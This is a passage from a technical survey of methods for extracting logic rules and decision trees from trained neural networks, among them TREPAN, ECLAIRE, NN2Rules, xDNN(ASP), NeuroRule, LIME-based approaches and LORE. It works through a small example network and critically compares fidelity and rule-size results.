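The operator applies every rule once. It maps sets of atoms to sets of atoms, so a network can compute it with one input unit and one output unit for each atom and one hidden unit for each rule. The input unit for each atom in a rule's body connects to the rule's hidden unit with weight 1, or −1 if "not" precedes the atom. The hidden unit's threshold is the number of atoms in the body without "not", minus one half, so the unit switches on only if the whole body is true. An output unit switches on if the hidden unit of at least one rule for its atom is on. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, trace this idea to Hölldobler and Kalinke.

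In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler take a network with on-off inputs and outputs and look for the simplest program whose operator gives the same outputs. They call the network on every combination of input values, which takes 2ⁿ calls for n inputs, and do not inspect the weights.

Their strongest result concerns definite programs, which contain no negation. Such a program can match a network only if the network is monotone, meaning that switching an input on never switches an output off. They call a definite program reduced if no body repeats an atom and no rule makes another redundant. Their algorithm extracts a reduced program by going through the inputs from fewest true atoms to most. It adds a rule whenever the network switches on an output that no existing rule derives, and the rule's body lists the atoms that are true in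 that input.

The four-input network is not monotone, because switching d on can turn the output off. Replacing d with an atom e that is true when d is 0 makes it monotone. The algorithm finds no rule with one condition, then adds three rules with two conditions, `a, b`, `a, c` and `a, e`. The only rule it adds with three conditions is `b, c, e`, because the existing rules cover the other triples. Replacing e with "not d" gives the same four rules as subset search.

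Lehmann and colleagues explain this agreement by proving that for any monotone network, there is exactly one reduced definite program with the same outputs. Suppose there were two, and the first contained a rule `h :- B` that the second lacked. When exactly the atoms in B are true, both programs must derive h, so the second must have a rule for h whose body is a proper subset of B. By the same argument, the first must have a rule for h whose body lies within that smaller one. That rule would make `h :- B` redundant, so the first program would not be reduced. The reduced program is therefore also the smallest definite program with those outputs.

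With negation, uniqueness fails. Lehmann and colleagues give two programs that compute the same operator:

```
p :- not p, not r.      p :- not p, not r.
p :- p, r.              p :- p, r.
p :- not p, q.          p :- q, r.
```

Here the atom p refers to the input when it appears in a rule's body and to the output when it appears in the head. The first two rules miss the case where q and r are true and p is false, and either version of the third rule covers it. Both programs have nine literals, and no smaller program works. A reader of the left-hand program learns that q matters when p is absent, while the right-hand program pairs q with r. Perfect fidelity and minimal size do not determine which of these explanations to give.

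The rule language also affects the size of the extracted rule set. In the second MONKS problem, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six features have a particular value. Towell and Shavlik can express this with one rule containing two M-of-N conditions. Lehmann and colleagues encode the features as true-or-false atoms, and their rules have no way to express counts, so their program has 104 rules.

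Background knowledge can shorten a program too. *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* (Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a network that yields one rule for harvesting ripe apples and another for harvesting ripe bananas. If the background knowledge states that apples and bananas are fruit, a single rule for harvesting ripe fruit replaces both. However, the reduced program is again not unique, this time even without negation, and the number of different reduced programs can grow exponentially with the combined size of the original program and the background knowledge.

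### The standard taxonomy

Researchers usually sort extraction methods with the taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). It includes decompositional methods, pedagogical methods, and eclectic methods, which combine the other two. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. TREPAN, for example, grows a decision tree by querying the network.

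The boundaries are less clear than these definitions suggest. Subset search is clearly decompositional and the exhaustive calls of Lehmann and colleagues are pedagogical, but other methods are harder to place. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) count validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although it cannot run without the weights, and MofN as eclectic, although it writes a rule for each unit. One therefore cannot tell from the label whether a method needs access to the weights, or whether its finished rules mention hidden units.

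### Deep networks

Most early decompositional methods handled one hidden layer. DeepRED, from 2016, extends the approach to deeper networks. It learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer, and converts the tree into rules with conditions such as "unit 3 is above 0.4". It then learns trees that predict each condition from the layer before, replaces the conditions with the resulting rules, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the network's inputs.

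Substituting one condition at a time makes the number of rules multiply. A rule with three conditions, each with four replacement rules, becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid this with ECLAIRE, which replaces the whole body of a rule at once. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. For each of these rules, it then labels every training input by whether the rule's body is true, and learns new rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. The numbers of replacement rules add up instead of multiplying, and the running time is polynomial.

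Their experiments compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with C5.0, a standard decision-tree learner, trained only on the network's inputs and outputs. The table gives each method's fidelity, followed by the average number of rules:

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant features | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor subtype | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
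| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC, particle physics | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but the evidence that using hidden layers helps is weaker. On the first task, the output depends on whether exactly one of two features is above one half. Neither feature is informative by itself, so a tree learner that chooses one split at a time has no useful first split, while the hidden layers already combine the two features. On the real datasets, ECLAIRE leads C5.0 by at most two percentage points, needs at least twice as many rules, and does worse on letter recognition. C5.0 was also trained only on the existing training inputs, although a pedagogical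 method can query the network on any number of new ones.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) instead extracts rules that match the network exactly. The method suits networks with categorical inputs and rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Within certain regions of the input space, every such unit is a linear function of the network's inputs. The method records each region as a rule, together with its linear function, and combines these records layer by layer. In a small example, a network with two hidden units classifies tomatoes by ripeness, and the extracted rule is that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

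The finished rules have 100% fidelity, but even small networks need many of them. For networks with hidden layers of six and three units, Lal and Mithal obtained 182 rules on a car dataset and 12,802 on an income dataset, counting only rules for the positive class. The number is high partly because of a shortcut that requires every rule to include the features in a fixed order without skipping any. Applied to the four-input network in the order a, b, c, d, the shortcut yields the bodies `a, b`; `a, not b, c`; `a, not b, not c, not d`; and `not a, b, c, not d`. There are still four rules, but they have 13 conditions instead of nine.

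Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example. On the income data, this left 553 rules with 99.2% fidelity overall and 98.2% fidelity on test cases that the network gets wrong. On a dataset about nursery admissions, fidelity on the network's errors fell to 53.1%, well below the 87.5% of a tree fitted to the network's outputs. The discarded rules were evidently needed to account for many of these errors.

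### xDNN(ASP)

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, January 2026) presents a method that outputs an answer set program. Like DeepRED, it works backward through the layers with C5.0, but it does not substitute the rules into one another. Each condition on a hidden unit becomes its own atom, and the program keeps separate rules for each layer. According to Trieu and Son, the size of the program therefore grows only linearly with the size of the network.

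They illustrate the method with a network that computes XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) using hidden layers of four and two units. With shorter names, and with the numerical tests on the inputs written as atoms, the extracted program is:

```
class(0) :- h2_low.
class(1) :- not h2_low.
h2_low :- h1_low.
h2_low :- h1_high.
h1_low :- not x, not y.
h1_high :- x, y.
```

The atom `h2_low` means that unit 0 in the second hidden layer has an activation of at most −0.372. For unit 1 in the first hidden layer, `h1_low` means an activation of at most 0.223, and `h1_high` means one above 0.746. If both inputs are 0 or both are 1, the program derives `h2_low` and the class is 0. Otherwise, negation as failure gives class 1.

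Trieu and Son tested larger networks on two synthetic datasets of ten features each. In the first, with 1,000 samples, the class is the XOR of two rounded features, and in the second, of three. Each test covered five network configurations:

| | Networks' accuracy | Programs' accuracy | Decision tree trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% | 84.4% |
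| XOR of three features | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% | 52.3% |

The programs are far more accurate than the decision tree, and more consistent than ECLAIRE's rules, whose accuracy in one configuration ranged from about 65% to 99.5% depending on how the data was split. But Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, so they do not report how often the two give the same output. In one three-feature configuration, the network is right 91.9% of the time and the program 83.4%. With two classes, they could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of inputs.

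### Whether the rules show how the network computes

Trieu and Son criticise explanations that cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, and offer their rules as an account of how the hidden layers interact. For that to hold, the rules have to pick out the units on which the output really depends. The activations in the small XOR network give reason for doubt:

| Inputs | Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | `h2_low` |
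|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | −0.33 | 0.22 | −0.36 | −0.31 | true |
| 0 1 | −0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.89 | false |
| 1 0 | 0.42 | 0.70 | −0.84 | 0.46 | false |
| 1 1 | −0.71 | 0.92 | −0.35 | −0.54 | true |

C5.0 selected unit 1, for which `h2_low` is true at the lowest and highest activations. A program using any of the other three units would also fit the data perfectly, since `h2_low` is true exactly when their activations are in the middle of their range. The weights between the layers would help show how much each unit contributes, but xDNN(ASP) learns its rules from activations and doesn't use those weights.

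Even an exact program may describe a different computation from the network's. The four-input network has no hidden units and adds up four weighted inputs. When its four rules are turned back into a network, the construction produces four hidden units, one for each rule, and an output unit that switches on if any of the four does. Both networks have the same outputs on all sixteen inputs, so the same four rules describe both, and it is impossible to tell from the rules which mechanism a network uses. ECLAIRE and NN2Rules use the hidden layers to find rules, but their finished rules also mention only inputs and describe only what the network outputs.

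MofN's rules are more likely to describe the mechanism, at least for networks built by KBANN. They keep the hidden units, and MofN deletes a cluster of links only after checking, in part by silencing the cluster, that it does not matter. In the promoter network, this showed that the network had learned to disregard the initial rules about the twist of the DNA helix. However, MofN averages the weights and retrains the thresholds before it writes any rules, so the rules describe an altered network. It also relies on hidden units keeping the meanings that KBANN gave them, and Towell and Shavlik found that they usually do. Hidden units in an ordinary network start without such meanings, and Bader and colleagues note that standard training tends to spread information across many units in a way that is very hard to interpret symbolically.

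Trieu and Son score each hidden unit by how often it appears in the heads and bodies of the extracted rules, and find that a few of the 128 units in one network account for most of the total score. A network with ten hidden units then reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the original. This shows that ten units are enough for the task, but not that the original network relied on the ten with the highest scores. Testing that would mean switching off the low-scoring units in the original network, without retraining it, and checking whether its outputs stay the same.

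## Fitting one theory to a whole input region

A pedagogical method needs only the network's outputs, so it can treat the search for a global theory as an ordinary learning problem in which labels are nearly free. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution D over the inputs on which the theory should match the network.
2. Draw inputs from D and call the network on each.
3. Fit a theory to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs.
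4. Draw new inputs from D, call the network on them too, and count how often the theory agrees.

The simplest version uses the network's training inputs as the sample. State and colleagues do this in three lines of code that replace the true labels with the network's predictions and fit a decision tree of depth three to them.

The fourth step needs new inputs because a theory can match a sample perfectly without generalising. For example, a program could have a rule for each sampled input on which the network outputs 1, and output 0 everywhere else. Each new label takes only one call to the network, so the estimate of agreement can be as precise as needed. If a theory agrees with the network on 95% of 1,000 new inputs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Anyone who uses those inputs to choose the best of several theories needs another sample for the final estimate.

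### Size and fidelity on the four-input network

The four-input network (output 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3) has only sixteen inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If all sixteen are equally likely, theories of increasing size give these results:

| Theory | Conditions | Fidelity | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `out.` | 0 | 50% | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011, 0100, 0101, 0111, 1001 |
| `out :- a.` | 1 | 87.5% | 0110, 1001 |
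| `out :- a.` with `out :- b, c, not d.` | 4 | 93.75% | 1001 |
| The four rules from subset search | 9 | 100% | none |

The first condition removes six of the eight errors. Removing one more takes three further conditions, and removing the last takes another five.

Adding a rule for `out` cannot correct the last error, because `out :- a.` already derives `out` on 1001 and further rules can only derive it on more inputs. Subset search replaces `out :- a.` with three narrower rules. Negation as failure offers a shorter repair if the language bias allows a new atom for exceptions:

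```
out :- a, not exception.
exception :- d, not b, not c.
out :- b, c, not d.
```

This program also matches the network on every input, with eight conditions instead of nine.

The theory a learner returns depends on how heavily it penalises errors. Suppose it minimises ILASP's score (length plus penalties) and can write rules only about the four inputs. At a penalty of 1 per error, `out :- a.` is best, with a score of 4. The two-rule theory becomes best when the penalty exceeds 4, and the exact theory when it exceeds 7.

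### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes how TREPAN fits its decision tree. Each internal node tests the input and sends it down one of two branches, and each leaf gives an output. The tree gives an output for every input, unlike the boxes that Thrun's method proves. Each path from the root to a leaf translates directly into a rule.

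Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree grows, because every split divides the examples between two branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating extra inputs and using the network to label them. Before choosing a test for a node, it draws inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, until it has at least 1,000 there. It draws each feature's value from a model of that feature's distribution in the training data.

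TREPAN's tests have the same m-of-n form as MofN's rules. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's outputs, then adds conditions one at a time as long as the separation improves. With each new condition, it either keeps m the same or raises it by one. No feature may appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because drawing an input that satisfies both could become a hard search problem.

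TREPAN grows the tree best-first. It always expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree is wrong because of n, so each expansion goes where there is most to gain.

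A node stays a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same output on at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. At the 95% confidence level that Craven and Shavlik use, this takes 52 sampled inputs that all have the same output. The user also limits the number of internal nodes, and Craven and Shavlik set this limit to 15 in their experiments.

On the four-input network, the best first test is a. Each branch then has a reach of 1/2 and a fidelity of 7/8, so each misclassifies 1/16 of all inputs. Where a is 1, the search ends with the test "at least 1 of b, c and not d", which separates 1001 from the other seven inputs. Where a is 0, it ends with "all 3 of b, c and not d", which separates 0110 from the other seven. Fidelity rises from 87.5% with one internal node to 93.75% with two and 100% with three. The finished tree is equivalent to the pair of M-of-N rules that describes this network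 exactly.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer, and compared its trees with those that C4.5, a standard tree learner, built from the true labels:

| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
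| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees are more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters is not statistically significant. Node counts understate their complexity, since one m-of-n test can mention many features. TREPAN's tree for protein-coding DNA still has only 36 feature mentions, against 155 for C4.5's, but its tree for promoters has 23.8, against 11.2.

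TREPAN's trees match the network more closely when it uses more inputs per node and can grow larger trees. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) raised the minimum to 10,000 inputs per node and the limit to 31 internal nodes, and also refined the search for tests. Fidelity rose on all four tasks. On promoters it rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average number of feature mentions rose from 23.8 to 105.5, making the trees much harder to read. Craven also applied TREPAN to groups of twenty networks that jointly diagnose telephone faults. The resulting trees averaged fewer than ten internal nodes and agreed with these groups on 89.3% of test cases.

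### Where to draw the samples

Craven argues that a small tree should concentrate on inputs that are likely to occur. Uniform sampling would suit the goal of equal fidelity everywhere, which he says a small tree often cannot achieve. He tested the idea on six tasks, using versions of TREPAN with parts removed. Sampling uniformly made fidelity considerably worse on three: heart disease, the pronunciation of English words and telephone faults. Using only the training inputs made it clearly worse on heart disease, pronunciation and promoters.

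On telephone faults, however, TREPAN did considerably better without extra samples. Craven attributes this to the features in this task depending on one another, while TREPAN draws each one separately. The same problem would arise with the earlier form, on which people must tick exactly one of the options b and c. If each option is ticked half the time, independent draws would produce samples with both options ticked or neither half the time, which no real form has. TREPAN can fit new feature distributions at each node to capture some of these dependencies, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks.

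A theory can still agree closely with the network on inputs from a distribution other than the one used to build it. Craven extracted a tree with four internal nodes from a network that decides whether an elevator should stop. He used only states recorded during downward traffic, and the tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of new states of that kind. With traffic in both directions, agreement was 90.8% or 91.9%, depending on how much of the traffic went up. Most of the disagreements were in states where the network gave stopping and continuing similar values.

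*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes TREPAC, an algorithm related to TREPAN that calculates how many samples and internal nodes it needs to keep the error below a chosen bound with a chosen probability.

### ILP systems as extractors

The third step of the procedure can use any learner, including one that produces logic programs directly. Lehmann (2005), in *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, tried five ILP systems: CProgol, Aleph, FOIL, FFOIL and Golem. He generated the examples from known programs rather than trained networks, by computing which atoms each program's rules derive from various inputs. A network that had learned the program would give the same outputs. He could then compare the programs the ILP systems learned with the originals.

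The first difficulty was the lack of negative examples. Consider this program:

```
r :- q.
q :- p.
```

If only p is true in the input, one application of the rules gives q but not r. However, `r :- p` follows logically from the two rules together, so a learner given it as a negative example would have to reject the correct program. Lehmann found no easy way around this and used only positive examples.

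The difficulty arises because the same atoms describe both inputs and outputs. Giving the outputs their own names removes it. In the four-input network, `out` is never an input, so "a and d do not give `out`" is a valid negative example.

Without negative examples, CProgol overgeneralised. The original program and the one it learned from eleven examples were:

```
k :- s, p.        k :- p.
k :- f, g, e.     k :- e.
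k :- z, p.
```

Every body on the left contains p or e, so the program on the right covers all the positive examples. But it wrongly derives k for 19 of the 64 combinations of the six input atoms, so its fidelity is about 70%. CProgol tries to compensate for missing negative examples by generating random ones, but here it could generate only the bare atom k, which gives no information about which conditions matter.

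CProgol did better with a program for addition. From twelve sums, such as 1 + 2 = 3, it recovered the two original rules exactly, helped by declarations of the allowed rules that already specified much of their form. Given the same sums, Aleph returned six clauses, three of which only restated individual examples. Golem found no general rules, Lehmann had no success with FFOIL, and FOIL's input format ruled it out in most cases. He concluded that ILP is an option for extracting definite programs with variables, and that CProgol was the best of the systems he tried. None of them gave good results on programs without variables, the form that most networks with a fixed list of inputs need.

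### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) replaces the learner with an evolutionary search. The search starts with 100 rule sets. Over 200 generations, it combines parts of good rule sets and randomly changes thresholds, conditions and whole rules. A condition compares a feature with a number or with another feature. Each rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to one class, and the rule set predicts the class with the largest total. A default rule applies if no other rule does. Because one rule can outweigh another, a reader has to consider every rule that applies to an input.

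The main objective is the share of sampled inputs on which the rule set gives the same output as the network. Kodavanti and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is fidelity to the network on the sample. An optional second objective favours rule sets with fewer conditions. When both objectives are used, the search keeps a rule set unless another is at least as good on both and better on one.

They tested the method on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each dataset, they trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and held out the cases with extreme values to test performance outside the training range. The second objective made the rule sets far smaller. The table gives the average number of conditions over ten runs, without and then with this objective:

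| | 80% split | 90% split | 95% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 → 1.5 | 73.3 → 1.9 | 64.4 → 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 132.4 → 7.0 | 75.0 → 6.5 | 117.0 → 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 102.9 → 5.8 | 101.2 → 13.9 | 196.8 → 10.1 |

Accuracy changed little, by between −1.3 and +2.3 percentage points across the three datasets and both kinds of test data. Most of the conditions in the larger rule sets were evidently unnecessary for predicting the true labels.

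Without the second objective, rules evolved on the network's outputs were also more accurate than rules evolved on the true labels in 15 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than a point. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels. They also report that NeuroRule's concise rule sets are consistently smaller than those evolved on the true labels, but in their figures this is true in only six of nine settings.

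In a third experiment, they assumed that the original data were no longer available. They drew random values within each feature's original range, labelled them with the network and evolved rules on the result. Accuracy was lower than for rules evolved on the original inputs, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points inside the training range and by 0 to 4.6 points outside it. They attribute the drop to random sampling, which makes the rules imitate the network even where it had little training data and is unreliable. If so, some of the lost accuracy may come from copying the network more faithfully. Fidelity figures would show whether the rules agree with the network more often, but the result tables compare the rules only with the true labels.

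### What accuracy reveals about fidelity

Even without fidelity figures, a difference in accuracy sets a minimum for how often a theory and a network disagree. Let u be the share of inputs on which the network is right and the theory is wrong, and let v be the share on which the theory is right and the network is wrong. On all other inputs, both are right or both are wrong, so

accuracy(T) − accuracy(f) = v − u.

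The theory T and the network f disagree on at least u + v of the inputs, which cannot be less than the difference between u and v. Therefore

P(T(x) ≠ f(x)) ≥ |accuracy(T) − accuracy(f)|.

The inequality also holds for averages over several runs, since it holds in each run.

On the breast cancer data with the 80% split, accuracy outside the training range is 0.909 for NeuroRule's rules and 0.759 for the network. The rules and the network therefore disagree on at least 15% of these cases, so fidelity is at most 85%. Inside the training range, the network is right on every test case, so the rules disagree with it exactly when they are wrong, and their fidelity equals their accuracy, 0.947.

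Kodavanti and colleagues regard the higher accuracy outside the range as a strength. As with MofN, this accuracy makes the rules more useful as a classifier but worse as an explanation. The network is wrong on 24.1% of these cases, and the rules must be right on at least 15 of those 24.1 percentage points, or 62% of the network's mistakes. The rules give the correct diagnosis in those cases, so they cannot explain why the network gave the wrong one. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) separates the two goals as rule extraction "using" neural networks and rule extraction "for" them.

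The inequality holds in one direction only, so similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity. Craven extracted a tree with five internal nodes from a network that predicts whether the dollar will rise or fall against the German mark. The network was right on 61.6% of test days and the tree on 60.6%, yet they disagreed on about a fifth of the days. These disagreements may matter little in practice, since trading on the tree's predictions gave nearly the same profits over time as trading on the network's. Craven explains that the tree captures the large predicted movements and misses many of those close to zero.

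When fidelity is known and there are only two classes, one can calculate u and v exactly, because whenever the theory and the network disagree, one of them is right. In Craven and Shavlik's results for promoters, u + v is 14.3% and u − v is 3.0%, so v, the share of sequences that the tree gets right and the network gets wrong, is about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of the sequences, so the tree reproduces only about 40% of the network's mistakes. For heart disease, the tree reproduces about 90% of them.

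### Distillation into logic networks

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, November 2026) uses a trained network to teach a model made of logic gates. Each gate applies an operation such as AND or OR to two inputs. During training, the operations and connections are chosen gradually, so the usual methods for training neural networks work. After training, each gate's operation and connections are fixed. The model then classifies an input by counting how many of the final gates support each class. In a hepatitis example, the model classifies a patient as diseased by a count of eight to seven.

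The training objective is a weighted sum of two errors, one measured against the network's output probabilities and the other against the true labels. The second error trains the logic model to match the labels even where the network is wrong, so the model is not purely a surrogate. Suh and Jha tested four variants on 20 datasets. With the best variant chosen for each dataset, accuracy (with every class weighted equally) was higher than without the network's help on 17 of them, although choosing the best of four by test accuracy favours the method. The largest gain was 15.55 percentage points, on a liver disease dataset.

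Suh and Jha don't report fidelity either, but the inequality again puts an upper bound on it. On letter recognition, the network's accuracy is 97.0% and the best logic model's is 75.5%, so they disagree on at least 21.5% of cases when every letter has equal weight. On the eye-movement and heart-disease data, the best logic model is more accurate than the network it was distilled from.

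## Fitting a theory around a single query

A local theory needs the same ingredients as a global one, except that the sample comes from around the query. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Perturb the query many times to obtain nearby inputs.
2. Call the network on each of them.
3. Give each input a weight that falls with its distance from the query.
4. Learn a short theory that agrees with the network on as much of the total weight as possible.

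Some methods replace the weights with a cut-off at a fixed radius. The fourth step can use any rule learner, such as ILASP, which Fossemò and colleagues use.

Take the four-input network (output 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3) and the query 0110. The table lists the query and the four inputs that are one flip away:

| Input | Flipped | Network | `out :- b, c, not d.` | `out :- a.` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
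| 0110 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0010 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0100 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-condition rule matches the network on all five inputs but on only ten of the full sixteen, because it misses six of the eight inputs for which the network outputs 1. The rule `out :- a.` matches the network on fourteen of the sixteen but on only four of the five, and its one error among the five is the query.

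If the sample contains all sixteen inputs, the choice between the two rules depends on the weights. Suppose we use LIME's weights, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the number of flips from the query. The three-condition rule makes three errors at two flips and three at three flips, so its errors have a total weight of 3e^(−4/σ²) + 3e^(−9/σ²). The rule `out :- a.` is wrong at the query and on 1001, which is four flips away, so its total is 1 + e^(−16/σ²). The totals are equal when the width σ is about 1.77. The three-condition rule is the best single rule at smaller widths, and `out :- a.` is the best at larger ones.

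### Rules in place of a linear model

LIME would fit a linear function to the same sample. The function −1 + b + c − d fits the network's outputs exactly on the five inputs in the table. If values of at least one half count as 1, it also gives the same answers as the three-condition rule on all sixteen inputs.

However, LIME gives its explanation as a list of weights, here 1 for b, 1 for c, −1 for d and 0 for a. A reader cannot tell from these weights whether b, c and the absence of d are all necessary or whether any one of them would be enough. For another network, which outputs 1 if b is 1, or c is 1, or d is 0, the same calculation at the query 0001 gives the same weights, and only the constant changes, from −1 to 1. Rules distinguish the two cases, because the first is one rule with three conditions and the second is three rules with one condition each.

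Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, point out similar gaps in explanations that highlight parts of an image. Highlighting an eye does not show that it has to be wide open, and highlighting cannot show that the absence of something matters. If a green block and a blue block are both highlighted, the reader cannot tell whether both merely have to be present or one has to be on top of the other.

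### LIME with Aleph

Rules can express such relations, but only if the relations vary across the sample. LIME switches off parts of an image, which shows whether a part matters but not whether its position relative to another part does. LIME-Aleph, by Rabold and colleagues, swaps parts instead. It builds on a 2018 version by Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, who had to define the visual concepts by hand.

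LIME first selects the k most important parts of the image. The program then records their colours and spatial relations, such as "left of", "above" and "directly on". For each relation between two parts, it swaps the two parts and runs the network on the new image. The new image becomes a positive example if the network's score for the concept is at least 0.8, and a negative example otherwise. All examples count equally, and Aleph looks for clauses that separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

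The test images show coloured squares on a grid. One network had learned to detect a green square to the left of a blue one. With k = 3, a single image gave seven examples, from which Aleph learned one rule stating exactly this relation.

The second concept was a tower with a blue square at the bottom and a cyan and a green square stacked on it in either order. With k = 3, Aleph's rule requires only that the cyan square be on top of another square. The rule is right on nine of the eleven examples, but these include only four different images, and it is right on three of them. Images repeat because each pair of touching squares stands in four of the recorded relations and the outer pair in two, and every relation within a pair leads to the same swap. A rule that places both the cyan and the green square above the blue one would be right on all four images. It would still be incomplete, because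 every image shows a stack of three squares, so Aleph could not learn from them that stacking matters.

With k = 4, which adds a piece of background, Aleph instead returned a rule that the cyan square is above the blue one. Rabold and colleagues describe both rules as too general.

### Default rules from LIME's output

In *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, Shakerin and Gupta (2018) build a global theory from local explanations. They run LIME on every row of a dataset and keep only the features it selects for that row. For one heart patient, LIME selects three of thirteen features, including a high cholesterol level and a type of chest pain. FOLD, an ILP system, then learns a program from the shortened rows, with the model's outputs as labels.

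FOLD learns defaults with exceptions. It starts from a general rule and adds positive conditions for as long as they help. If the rule still covers negative examples, FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself to learn what the exceptions have in common. Given two birds that fly, a penguin and a cat, it returns:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

In the heart program, one type of chest pain indicates disease unless the patient has no narrowed major vessels.

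Shakerin and Gupta tested the method on boosted decision trees, not neural networks. Over ten datasets, FOLD's programs averaged an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.82 for Aleph on the original data. They also had fewer rules than Aleph's on eight of the datasets. Aleph still scored 0.82 when it learned from the rows that LIME had shortened, so LIME's selection alone does not explain the gain.

Shakerin and Gupta shorten the whole dataset before they split it for cross-validation, so the held-out rows also contain only what LIME selected with the model's help. These scores therefore do not measure how the programs would perform on new rows that LIME has not processed.

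### LORE's rules and counterfactuals

A random sample around a query may contain few inputs with the opposite output, which leaves a learner little to contrast the query with. LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, therefore runs a genetic algorithm twice, once to find nearby inputs with the same output as the query and once to find nearby inputs with a different one. Each run starts from copies of the query. Over ten generations, it exchanges some feature values between copies, replaces others with random values, and keeps the inputs with the highest fitness. An input gains one point for having the desired output and up to one more for being close to the query, but loses a point if it is identical to the query.

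LORE then fits a decision tree to the combined sample. The query's path through the tree becomes the rule. Paths that lead to the other output become counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps the ones where the query fails the fewest conditions. In one example, a bank denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that the bank denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. One counterfactual rule requires an income above 900, and another requires a different job.

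For the query 0110, a tree that tests b, c and d in turn gives the rule `out :- b, c, not d.` and three counterfactuals, one for each condition. All three changes switch the network's output to 0. But the first counterfactual rule, "if b is 0, the output is 0", holds only near the query and is wrong for three of the eight inputs with b = 0.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, reoffending and credit, with three kinds of black box. On average, the tree gave the same output as the black box for 96% of queries. On the generated neighbours, which were also its training data, its fidelity was 0.993 (F1 score). The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When a query was changed just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule, the tree and the black box agreed only about 59% of the time. With four simpler ways of choosing neighbours, they agreed only 35% to 50% of the time.

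For neural networks, LORE matched the network's output on the query more often than LIME did on the reoffending data (98.7% against 90.2%), but less often on the credit data (98.0% against 100%) and the income data (91.8% against 99.8%).

### Real neighbours

Changing features independently can produce impossible inputs, like the form with two mutually exclusive options both ticked. This is a serious problem for a deep relational machine, a network whose inputs are true-or-false statements about a structured object, such as "this molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring."

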